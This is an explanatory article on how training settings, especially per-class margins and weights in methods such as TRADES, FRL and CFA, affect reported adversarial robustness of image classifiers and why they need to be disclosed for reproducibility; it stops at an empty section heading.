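# Hyperparameter reporting and reproducibility in adversarial robustness research: why per-class settings need to be disclosed

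## How a robustness result is produced and which settings enter it

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and researchers usually summarize a model's robustness as a single percentage. That percentage depends on the model and on hyperparameters, or settings, which are values chosen by a researcher or a fixed rule, unlike the weights that the model learns from data. Some training methods use a different value of a setting for each class, so a ten-class problem can have ten values where a reader would expect one.

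### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong output. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that changes too small to see could be used to alter a network's prediction at will. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled a whole column of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, the designed changes reduced accuracy to 0%, while noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left it at 51%.

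A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is often any misclassification. They advise assuming that the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, because a defender can't count on keeping the algorithm secret. Capabilities are usually defined by a distance ε, the test budget, and the attacker may replace an input x with any x′ within ε of it.

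For images, the usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each one by up to 8. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small images in ten and a hundred classes) and 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*).

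The budget is a convention. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. Some images altered within the budget no longer clearly show their original class, so 100% robust accuracy is probably not the right ceiling. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people also misclassify many of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that a very robust model gets wrong.

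### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L, a measure of error, small on the training images. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

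Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the change to the image, and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. When the ε used in training differs from the test budget, we call it the training margin, and write it as ε_k when it is specific to class k.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point near the image, PGD repeats the step

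xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ; xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss. PGD uses only its sign, so each step moves every pixel value up or down by the same step size α, and the projection Π pulls the result back inside the ε limit whenever a step overshoots it. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes a single step of size ε. PGD adds the step size, the number of steps and the number of random restarts as settings. To check how good the approximation is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses were close together, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks would do little better on those networks.

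TRADES, the other training method that matters most here, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a model's error under attack into two parts: errors on the clean image, and cases where the clean image comes out right but some permitted change flips the answer. The loss has a term for each part:

L(θ; x, y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of K( f(x), f(x′) )

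The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. In the second, K measures how much the model's output probabilities on the altered image differ from those on the clean one (later papers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The regularization weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

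### Robust accuracy and the weak class it can hide

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a model classifies every x′ within the test budget ε correctly. Researchers estimate it by running an attack and counting the inputs on which the attack fails, so the measured figure is an upper estimate, and a stronger attack can lower it. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scored 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Bunzel counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.4% and a best of 75.28%.

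Computing the same share over the test images of one class k gives that class's robust accuracy, and the lowest of these figures is the worst-class robust accuracy. If every class has equally many test images, the overall figure is the plain average of the class figures. Very different models can share an average, as two invented ones do here:

| Robust accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
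| Class 1 | 55% | 70% |
| Class 2 | 52% | 65% |
| Class 3 | 48% | 50% |
| Class 4 | 45% | 15% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% |

Real models look more like B. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet18, a standard mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training. At 8/255 it had a robust accuracy of 67% on "automobile" and 17% on "cat". Clean accuracy on the two classes was 93% and 65%. In their breakdown of all ten classes, cat, deer, bird and dog each fall below 35% under attack, while the other six lie above 48%. (The paper's figures vary slightly from place to place: the clean error on "cat" appears as 32.8%, 33.8% and 34.8%. Different runs or checkpoints could explain that.)

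CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so unequal amounts of data can't explain the gap. With ordinary training, the same kind of network had clean errors between 1.8% and 11.3%, and "cat" was already the hardest class, so adversarial training seems to widen an existing difference. Xu and colleagues show how this can happen in a toy problem with two bell-shaped clouds of points, one more spread out than the other. A linear classifier trained to withstand changes of size ε behaves as though both clouds had moved ε closer together. Its best boundary then shifts towards the spread-out class, which gains errors on clean data while the compact class loses some. The toy model proves little about deep networks, but Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, still found "cat" to be the weakest class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Their measure is a guaranteed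 lower bound under a different distance, so the ordering of the classes can be compared with robust accuracy at 8/255, but the values can't.

### From data split to published table

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into training, validation and test sets. The model learns its weights from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to compare settings and saved versions of the model. They should use the test set only at the end, to estimate performance on images that played no part in any choice. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) point out in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that picking a model because it did well on the test images leaks information about those images into the choice. The test score is then no longer an independent check.

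One published result shows how many choices come before the final number. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, report an overall robust accuracy of 50.1% on CIFAR-10 and a worst-class robust accuracy of 26.5%, for TRADES combined with a rule that adjusts the training margin and β for each class as training goes on. Plain TRADES reached 48.3% and 21.7% in their experiments. These are the choices behind the higher pair of numbers:

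| Step | What Wei and colleagues chose |
|---|---|
| Data split | 2% of each class's training images for validation, the rest for training |
| Model | PreActResNet-18 |
| Optimization | 200 epochs (passes through the training data); learning rate 0.1, cut tenfold after epochs 100 and 150; momentum 0.9; weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Training attack and loss | Initial margin 8/255, initial β of 6 |
| Per-class rule | Constants of 0.3 for the margin and 0.5 for β |
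| Weight averaging | From epoch 50, decay rate 0.85, using only versions with at least 20% worst-class robust accuracy on validation data |
| Checkpoint selection | The version with the highest sum of overall and worst-class robust accuracy |
| Test | AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, at 8/255 |
| Repetition | Mean of five independent runs |

That makes about fifteen numbers chosen before the final attack starts, even in a well-documented paper. Several of them particularly affect the weakest class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the validation set holds only 100 per class. With a sample that small, a class whose true robust accuracy was 20% could easily score anywhere from 12% to 28%, so the 20% threshold is a fairly noisy filter.

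Checkpoint selection, the choice of which saved version of the model to report, can matter even more. In one run of ordinary adversarial training, Wei and colleagues saw overall robust accuracy peak at 53.2% at epoch 108, with the worst class at 23.5%. Two epochs later, overall accuracy was 52.6% and worst-class accuracy was 28.1%. A reader told only that the results came from the "best" checkpoint couldn't tell which pair to expect. Wei and colleagues give their selection rule, but they don't say there which data they used to measure the two accuracies.

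### Four levels at which a setting can vary

A researcher can use one value of a setting for every dataset. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report TRADES with β = 6 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A researcher can also choose a separate value for each dataset. For their training attack, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps and a margin of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on MNIST, and 7 steps and a margin of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In both cases the setting is shared within a dataset, because all classes get the same value.

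A per-class setting differs between classes, whether a person sets it by hand or a rule computes it, as in Wei and colleagues' method. Other methods adapt to each input. Wei and colleagues compare theirs with one that adjusts the strength of the training attack for each image. The test budget is normally the same for all classes and images. If "cat" faced a weaker attack than "automobile" at test time, their robust accuracies would not be comparable.

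What a paper has to disclose depends on how its margins are set. If all classes share one margin, the paper has to report one number. If researchers fix ten margins by hand, it has to report all ten and explain how they were chosen. A rule that recomputes ten margins after each of 200 epochs produces about 2,000 values, but the paper doesn't need to list them all. The formula, its constants and its starting values are enough to run the procedure again, though the margins will vary slightly between runs. The final margins are still worth reporting because they let others check whether a second run produced similar values.

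### Reproduction, replication and the open question

Université Grenoble Alpes' *Reproducibility definition* follows Lorena Barba's account, in which reproducing a result means rerunning the original code on the original data, while replicating it means reaching the same findings in a new study with new data. According to the same page, the Association for Computing Machinery changed its terms in 2020 to match the wider usage. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) draws finer distinctions, such as between direct and conceptual replicability. Robustness research relies on fixed benchmark datasets, so the useful distinction is that a reproduction reruns the original code and settings, while a replication rebuilds the experiment from the paper's description.

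If a paper doesn't mention its per-class margins, someone who reruns the original code still gets them, but someone working from the paper has to guess. If their numbers are then lower than the reported ones, they can't easily tell whether they guessed wrong or the original result was fragile.

When some of these choices go unreported, what a reader can conclude from a robustness number depends partly on the claim. If the trained model has been released, anyone can attack it again, so the missing training settings hardly matter to the claim that this model withstands a particular attack. Unreported choices matter much more to the claim that a method is better than its rivals, since the advantage might come from the method itself, from settings tuned more carefully for it than for the others, or from the choice of checkpoint. They matter most to worst-class claims, because worst-class robustness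 is measured on fewer images and can change by several points between neighbouring epochs.

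## Settings shared by all classes and tuned for each dataset

Training settings that are the same for every class can change robust accuracy by more than the differences between published methods. The best-known evidence comes from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which started from the benchmark finding that ordinary PGD adversarial training, stopped early as Rice, Wong and Kolter recommended, did about as well as almost every method proposed since, including TRADES. Something besides early stopping had to differ, because the TRADES code also stopped training early, and Rice and colleagues' models were well ahead of Mądry and colleagues' even without it.

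Pang and colleagues found the differences in the code. TRADES used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, while Rice and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, which discourages a network from fitting its training images too closely. The two programs also drew PGD's random starting points from different distributions and ran batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network, in different modes while generating attacks. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy could differ by about 5 points between these two groups of settings.

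They then collected the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods, all evaluated on CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Values across the 21 methods |
|---|---|
| Highest learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Training length | 30 to 300 epochs |
| Batch size (images per training step) | 32 to 256 |
| Weight decay | 1 × 10⁻⁴ in 4 methods, 2 × 10⁻⁴ in 9, 5 × 10⁻⁴ in 8 |

### How far one setting moves the result

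To measure the effects, Pang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a default recipe and changed one or a few settings at a time. The recipe was PGD adversarial training for 110 epochs, with batches of 128 images, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They tested at ε = 8/255 with AutoAttack and with PGD-10, which here means ten PGD steps and five random restarts. These are their results for weight decay on WRN-34-10, a network much larger than ResNet-18:

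| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Reducing the weight decay from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ lowered accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD-10 and 5.8 under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, so a researcher who tuned on it would have no reason to prefer one value over another. An even larger network lost 7.8 and 5.7 points. With a small weight decay, the networks learned faster but overfit sooner. Cutting the learning rate before overfitting began didn't close the gap, so stopping at the wrong moment can't fully explain it.

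These effects are large by the standards of the field. Pang and colleagues list four leading published methods from the AutoAttack leaderboard of the time, for models trained without extra data and tested at 8/255. Their scores ranged from 52.84% to 53.74%. The change in weight decay moved AutoAttack accuracy by about six times that 0.9-point range.

Most of the other settings mattered less. On ResNet-18, raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training changed robust accuracy by at most about 0.4 points. Mild label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, added between 0.5 and 1 point, but Pang and colleagues advise care with it because it can cause gradient masking. Replacing the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 4.5 points.

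Some settings also depend on each other. With batches of 512 images and the default learning rate, WRN-34-10 had 50.17% accuracy under PGD-10. Multiplying the learning rate by four to match the larger batch brought accuracy back to 55.49%. Someone who tested batch sizes at a single learning rate would have concluded that large batches reduce robustness.

To check their findings, Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. On the largest network, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.59% to 54.39%, which put the 2019 method back ahead of every other method on their list. How much of the gain came from weight decay depends on the baseline. At a test budget of 0.031, almost the same as 8/255, their retrained WRN-34-10 averaged 54.28% over five runs. That is 2.4 points above their own rerun with the old weight decay, but only 1.2 points above the original released TRADES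 model. The runs varied by only about 0.2 points, so the rerun probably differed from the original in some other way.

Raising weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ on WRN-34-10 improved PGD training by 3.5 points, but improved FastAT by only 1.1 points and FreeAT by 1.4, both of which use less compute. So the choice of weight decay affects the gaps between methods even when they all share the same value.

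Pang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets. Later work has adopted their recipe to some extent. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), for instance, uses the same weight decay and follows their 110-epoch schedule in some experiments, but uses 200 epochs in others to match the leading methods in its comparisons.

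### Tuning on more than one dataset

The case for choosing settings separately for each dataset is older. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, studied adversarial training by varying the training margin and the share of images in each batch that the training attack altered. They trained 50 combinations on MNIST and 50 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and repeated each one ten times. Different combinations worked well on the two datasets, and on SVHN robust accuracy had several separate peaks and valleys. They concluded that no single combination would suit both datasets.

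They then ran automatic searches, choosing settings on validation images and keeping a separate test set. The best results after 50 tries were:

| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Test budget | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Best training margin | 0.49 | 0.049 |
| Best share of altered images | 86% | 48% |
| Robust accuracy | 93.4% | 40.0% |
| Clean accuracy | 97.4% | 70.9% |

For both datasets, the best training margin was about 1.6 times the test budget, so the two best settings differ mostly in the share of altered images. The networks also differed (a small one for MNIST, a ResNet-32 for SVHN), so the experiment can't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the model.

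The best settings also depend on how much clean accuracy the researcher is willing to lose. When Duesterwald and colleagues limited that loss to 14 points on SVHN, the search selected a margin of 0.032 and altered only 22% of the images. Robust accuracy fell slightly, to 38.3%, while clean accuracy rose to 85.6%. Papers should therefore report the rule used to choose the settings as well as the settings themselves.

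Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) ran a much larger search in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, training 19,208 configurations on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10 over about 50,000 GPU hours. Many of their models were trained ordinarily first and then adversarially, and they asked whether the two phases should share a learning rate, momentum and batch size. Tuning the phases separately reduced clean error by up to 80% and adversarial error by up to 43%.

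Those figures are the largest relative reductions from choosing new settings for the adversarial phase, across all possible settings of the ordinary phase, good or bad. When Mendes and colleagues compared the best separately tuned configuration with the best shared one, the average reduction was 9% for clean error and 5% for adversarial error. A 5% reduction lowers an adversarial error of 50% to 47.5%, which is useful but much smaller than the maximum reductions.

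Even that gain comes partly from searching more configurations. Separate tuning raised the number from 320 to 2,560, and the larger set includes all of the smaller one, so its best result could not be worse. The models also trained for just 16 epochs, with two candidate values for each of the three settings. Still, a plausible reason for the effect is that an already trained network needs only small adjustments to cope with attacks. The configurations with the largest improvements did use lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase.

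### The best setting depends on the attack

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied attackers who can't see inside the model. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters images to fool substitute models, hoping they will also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and learns from its answers. Zimmer and Karame varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size of ordinarily trained networks, then tested them on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and up to 500 queries per image.

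For a single ResNet-18, the learning rate had opposite effects on the two kinds of robustness:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Across all the set-ups tested, including voting ensembles, a lower learning rate raised robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 points, and a higher one raised robustness to query attacks by up to 28 points. The proposed explanation is that a high learning rate produces a smoother model. Smoothness makes the small steps of a query attack less effective, but it also makes the target more like the attacker's substitute models, which tend to be smooth.

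They then searched 100 configurations for a compromise. The best single network reached 51% against transfer attacks and 30% against query attacks, with 87% clean accuracy. An adversarially trained model did better by 18 and 38 points respectively, but needed much more computation to train. These results don't show which learning rate suits adversarial training, and they are weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who knows the weights. They do show that a researcher who reports a tuned setting should also name the attack used to tune it.

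### How tuning gets mixed up with the method

Suppose a team invents a training method and compares it with an established baseline on CIFAR-10. While developing the new method, they try several learning rates and weight decays and keep what works. For the baseline, they download the published code and run it once with settings its inventors chose years earlier, perhaps for another network or dataset. They then publish the difference between the two scores.

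That difference has two parts:

reported gap = method gap + missed tuning

The method gap is the new method's tuned score minus the score the baseline would have reached with the same amount of tuning. Missed tuning is the improvement the baseline would have gained from that tuning. It doesn't measure the new method, but a reader who sees only the two published scores can't separate it from the method gap. In Pang and colleagues' weight-decay results, a PGD baseline left at a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would score 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than a tuned one.

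The following example uses invented numbers. Both methods can use the same five configurations, and the baseline inherited configuration 1. For simplicity, validation and test scores agree in this example.

| Configuration | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (inherited) | 47.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 48.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| 4 | 50.9% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 47.1% |

The team tries all five configurations for the new method but only the inherited one for the baseline. It reports 50.8% against 47.0%, a lead of 3.8 points. Trying all five for the baseline as well raises its score by 4.6 points to 51.6%, which is 0.8 points above the new method. The reported lead is the 4.6 points the baseline missed by not being tuned, minus the 0.8 points by which the new method is worse.

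Even when both methods get the same tuning budget, which one scores higher depends on the size of that budget. The new method leads by 1.0 point with configuration 1 alone and by 1.7 with configurations 1 and 2. The baseline leads once each method gets three or more. Comparing the methods after two configurations or after five is legitimate, but readers need to know which comparison the paper is making.

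This can happen without bad faith. People naturally spend more time on the method they are developing, and running a baseline exactly as published can seem like the most faithful way to treat it. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) found this pattern in a neighbouring field, the classification of ordinary images from very small training sets. With 50 training images per class, a carefully tuned baseline clearly beat the baselines in earlier papers, while the methods those papers proposed came out much closer to their published scores when rerun. The data splits and training procedures didn't match exactly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers had tuned their own methods and left the baselines at default settings.

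Robustness research has a clear case of its own. Earlier papers had reported that Transformers, a newer family of networks, were more robust than convolutional networks such as ResNets. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, adversarially trained one network of each kind, similar in size, on ImageNet. The answer depended on the training recipe. These are their robust accuracies at 4/255 under a 100-step PGD attack:

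| Training | ResNet-50 | Transformer (DeiT-S) |
|---|---|---|
| Both with the ResNet recipe | 32.3% | 31.9% |
| Each with its own recipe | 32.3% | 40.3% |
| Each with its own recipe, but ResNet-50 with the Transformer's activation function | 40.3% | 40.3% |

An activation function is the simple formula a network applies to its internal values between layers. Changing it in ResNet-50 closed a gap with the Transformer that earlier work had attributed to the whole design of the network. The gap also closed under AutoAttack, where ResNet-50 rose from 26.41% to 35.51% and the Transformer scored 35.50%.

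The problem can persist even in a benchmark built to avoid it. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reran more than twenty methods, most of them designed to reduce the computation adversarial training needs, with one network per dataset and the same optimizer, schedule and data. They write that every method used weight averaging, which smooths the weights over the course of training. But their tables list PGD training both with and without it, and on CIFAR-10 it raises AutoAttack accuracy from 44.33% to 50.49%. LIET, a faster method that Pan and Yao had helped to develop, scores 49.99%, which is 5.7 points above plain PGD training but 0.5 below the averaged version. Because LIET uses averaging too, only the averaged version is a fair comparison, and LIET's advantage over it on CIFAR-10 is that it trains in a little over a third of the time.

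### The case for tuning on each dataset

There are good reasons to tune settings for each dataset instead of using one fixed recipe. People who deploy a model normally tune it on their own data, so they want to know how well a method performs after tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) takes this view. It covers 1,440 combinations of dataset, pretrained network, loss and fine-tuning procedure, with optimized settings, and criticizes earlier robustness benchmarks for applying the same settings to everything they compared.

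A fixed recipe can also make a good method look bad. Bai and colleagues' Transformer lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy when they trained it with the usual ResNet recipe, and ResNet-50's training collapsed with the Transformer's optimizer. The Transformer's own recipe also failed at first, giving about 4% robust accuracy under a short PGD attack. Accuracy rose to about 44% once Bai and colleagues introduced the image augmentations gradually over the first ten epochs. Without this tuning, they might have concluded that adversarial training hardly works on this Transformer.

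Low scores under a shared recipe are therefore hard to interpret. NuAT, one of the less compute-intensive methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark, reached 50.10% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training with weight averaging reached 26.90%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, NuAT scored 10.20%. The shared settings may have suited NuAT badly, or the method may work poorly with many classes. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) give some support to the second explanation in *SORA*. They used published settings for Tiny-ImageNet where these existed, and NuAT still scored 11.95% on a different network, while most other methods scored between 14% and 15%.

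Teymourian and colleagues also offer the best argument against tuning, at least for methods whose main appeal is that they need little compute. If such a method needs a long search on every new dataset, they argue, its users might as well use PGD training. They therefore reversed the usual bias by keeping one set of settings for their own method, SORA, on every dataset and network, while adjusting the baselines' settings on some of the new datasets. They report spending at least as much time on the search for many of the baselines as on the search for SORA. They concede that some baselines come close to SORA when tuned for a particular dataset and network.

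This design makes SORA's lead more convincing, though it doesn't guarantee that every baseline ran properly. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, TRADES scored 48.28% under AutoAttack with one 18-layer network and 18.64% with a closely related one. The second network also scored 18.64% on clean images and under every other attack, as it would if it gave every image the same label. That training run probably failed, and a few more tries might have fixed the problem.

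Researchers should be free to tune settings, but they should report how they did it. A paper should list the settings tried, their ranges, the number of configurations, the computing time, and the data and attack used to choose between configurations. Researchers should also give the baselines the same tuning budget. These recommendations are compatible with those of Pang and colleagues, who advise either tuning carefully on validation data or following a recipe that others have tested for a long time.

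An equal tuning budget can mean the same number of configurations or the same number of hours, so the unit needs to be stated. On Pan and Yao's hardware, one CIFAR-10 run took 7,027 seconds for PGD training with weight averaging and 2,605 for LIET. Fifty configurations of each would take about 98 and 36 hours. Equal hours would allow 2.7 times as many configurations for LIET. Counting configurations seems better when the claim is about the robustness a method can reach, and counting hours when the claim is about efficiency.

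Tuning every baseline takes a lot of computation, but two findings suggest ways to limit it. When Duesterwald and colleagues searched over two settings, all three search methods came close to their best results after about 50 tries. Mendes and colleagues showed that researchers can screen configurations with a weaker training attack that needs less computation. Results with 5 or 10 PGD steps nearly always had a correlation above 0.8 with results at 20 steps, and usually above 0.9. The single-step attack was less dependable, with correlations as low as 0.53. Using the number of PGD steps as an extra way to save time made their search up to 2.1 times faster.

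Giving every method the same number of tries also favours methods with few settings, because those tries cover a larger share of their possible combinations. The effect is large when settings differ by class. Trying three values of one shared training margin takes three configurations, but trying every combination of three values for each of ten classes takes 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

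## Training methods that give each class its own settings

Trying separate values for ten classes takes too many training runs, so methods with per-class settings compute the values from a formula. A researcher chooses a few constants, and the formula turns a measure of each class's difficulty into a training margin, a regularization weight or a weight in the loss. The three main examples are Fair Robust Learning (FRL), CFA and DAFA. All three raise worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they differ in whether they give a hard class a larger or smaller margin.

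### FRL

Xu and colleagues proposed FRL in the same paper that documented the gap between "automobile" and "cat". They split each class's robust error into the same two parts as TRADES does: clean error, and boundary error on images that the model gets right until someone attacks them. In their PGD-trained model, the class with the most clean errors isn't the one with the most boundary errors:

| Class | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
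|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 6.1% | 28.2% | 34.3% |
| Cat | 34.8% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Deer | 20.8% | 53.9% | 74.7% |

FRL minimizes the overall robust error under two limits, which apply to every class k:

clean error of k − average clean error ≤ τ₁

boundary error of k − average boundary error ≤ τ₂

Xu and colleagues enforce the limits with Lagrange multipliers, which here are extra weights φ that start at zero and grow for as long as a class exceeds its limit. They measure the errors on 300 validation images per class, update the weights, train the model some more, and repeat. The update is

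φ_k ← φ_k + α · (error of k − average error − τ)

with one φ for clean error and another for boundary error. A larger φ makes that error count for more in the next round of training. The step size α starts at 0.05, and both limits are either 5 or 7 percentage points.

Reweighting alone did little for boundary errors. When Xu and colleagues increased the weight on the boundary error of "deer" by up to 4.5 times, that error fell but the clean error rose. Increasing the training margin for "deer" by up to 2.5 times reduced its boundary error without raising its clean error. They therefore added a version of FRL that changes the margins:

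ε_k ← ε_k · exp( α · (boundary error of k − τ₂) )

This formula doesn't match the algorithm in the same paper, which also subtracts the average boundary error. To see how much that matters, take the errors in the table above, a limit of 5 points, a starting margin of 8/255 and 40 updates with α = 0.05. Xu and colleagues cap every margin at 16/255 to protect clean accuracy. If the errors stayed fixed, the margins would end up as follows:

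| Class | Average subtracted | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 5.8/255 | 12.7/255 |
| Cat | 8.6/255 | 16/255 (capped) |
| Deer | 9.7/255 | 16/255 (capped) |

The errors would change during real training, so these aren't predictions of what FRL does. But someone rebuilding FRL from the paper would have to choose between the first reading, which moves margin from easy classes to hard ones, and the second, which raises it for every class.

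These are the CIFAR-10 results with both limits at 5 points, converted from errors to accuracies. The attack is PGD at 8/255:

| Training | Clean, overall | Clean, worst class | Robust, overall | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| FRL, weights | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| FRL, margins | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
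| FRL, both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

The combined version raises worst-class robust accuracy by 13 points over PGD training and 8 over TRADES, though its overall robust accuracy is 3.4 points lower than that of TRADES. On SVHN, worst-class robust accuracy also rises, from 26.3% with PGD training to 36.0%.

It's harder to tell how much the margins contribute. As written, the algorithm still reweights clean errors in the "margins" version, so none of the FRL rows changes the margins alone. The order above also reverses on the larger WRN-28, where the margins version reached 29.5% on the worst class and the weights version 23.2%. No run in the comparison gave every class the same larger margin.

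Readers can learn little about the final model from the limits alone. With both limits set at 5 points, the combined version's worst class had a clean error 9.8 points above average on the test images, and the worst boundary error was 8.8 points above average. The algorithm is supposed to continue until the model satisfies every limit, so either the gaps were much smaller on the validation images or training stopped for another reason. A reader who knows τ₁, τ₂ and α still can't work out the final margins for "cat" or "deer".

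### CFA

CFA, the method behind the 26.5% worst-class result described earlier, has a simpler rule. Wei and colleagues measure t_k, the robust accuracy on class k's training images, and set

ε_k = (λ₁ + t_k) · ε

β_k = (λ₂ + t_k) · β

Here ε and β are the usual shared values, and λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. Suppose λ₁ = 0.5 and ε = 8/255. A hard class with t_k = 0.2 gets a margin of 0.7 × 8/255 = 5.6/255, and an easy class with t_k = 0.7 gets 1.2 × 8/255 = 9.6/255. CFA therefore trains hard classes against weaker attacks than easy ones, and recomputes the margins as each class's training accuracy changes.

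Wei and colleagues used a different λ₁ for each base method: 0.5 for plain adversarial training, 0.3 for TRADES and 0.7 for FAT (friendly adversarial training, which uses milder attacks). The effect on the same two classes is:

| λ₁ | Margin at t_k = 0.2 | Margin at t_k = 0.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.0/255 | 8.0/255 | 4.0/255 |
| 0.5 | 5.6/255 | 9.6/255 | 4.0/255 |
| 0.7 | 7.2/255 | 11.2/255 | 4.0/255 |

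The differences between the classes' margins depend only on their accuracies. Changing λ₁ raises or lowers all the margins together, so in practice it acts as a shared setting. With λ₁ = 0.3, a class needs 70% robust training accuracy to get the usual margin of 8/255. If most classes fall short of that, CFA with TRADES mostly uses smaller margins than ordinary TRADES, and comparing the two methods measures the combined effect of a lower average margin and different margins for each class.

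The paper also has a misprint in its algorithm, which uses ε where the equation for β_k uses β. Following the algorithm literally with λ₂ = 0.5 and t_k = 0.2 would give a regularization weight of 0.7 × 8/255, or about 0.02, instead of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. TRADES would then have almost no robustness term. Most people would therefore notice that something was wrong, but they would need the equation to fix it.

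Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) released a public repository, *Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training*, that includes trained models for all three base methods. According to its instructions, the repository is under construction. The only example command they include is for plain adversarial training with λ₁ = 0.5. It leaves out the constants for TRADES and FAT, and it doesn't help resolve the misprint because plain adversarial training has no β.

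*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also describes the rule differently, stating that CFA adjusts margins using robust accuracy on a validation set. The rule uses training accuracy, and CFA uses the validation images later to choose which versions of the model to average. Training accuracy is usually higher than validation accuracy, so someone who followed the paper's description would get smaller margins.

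### DAFA

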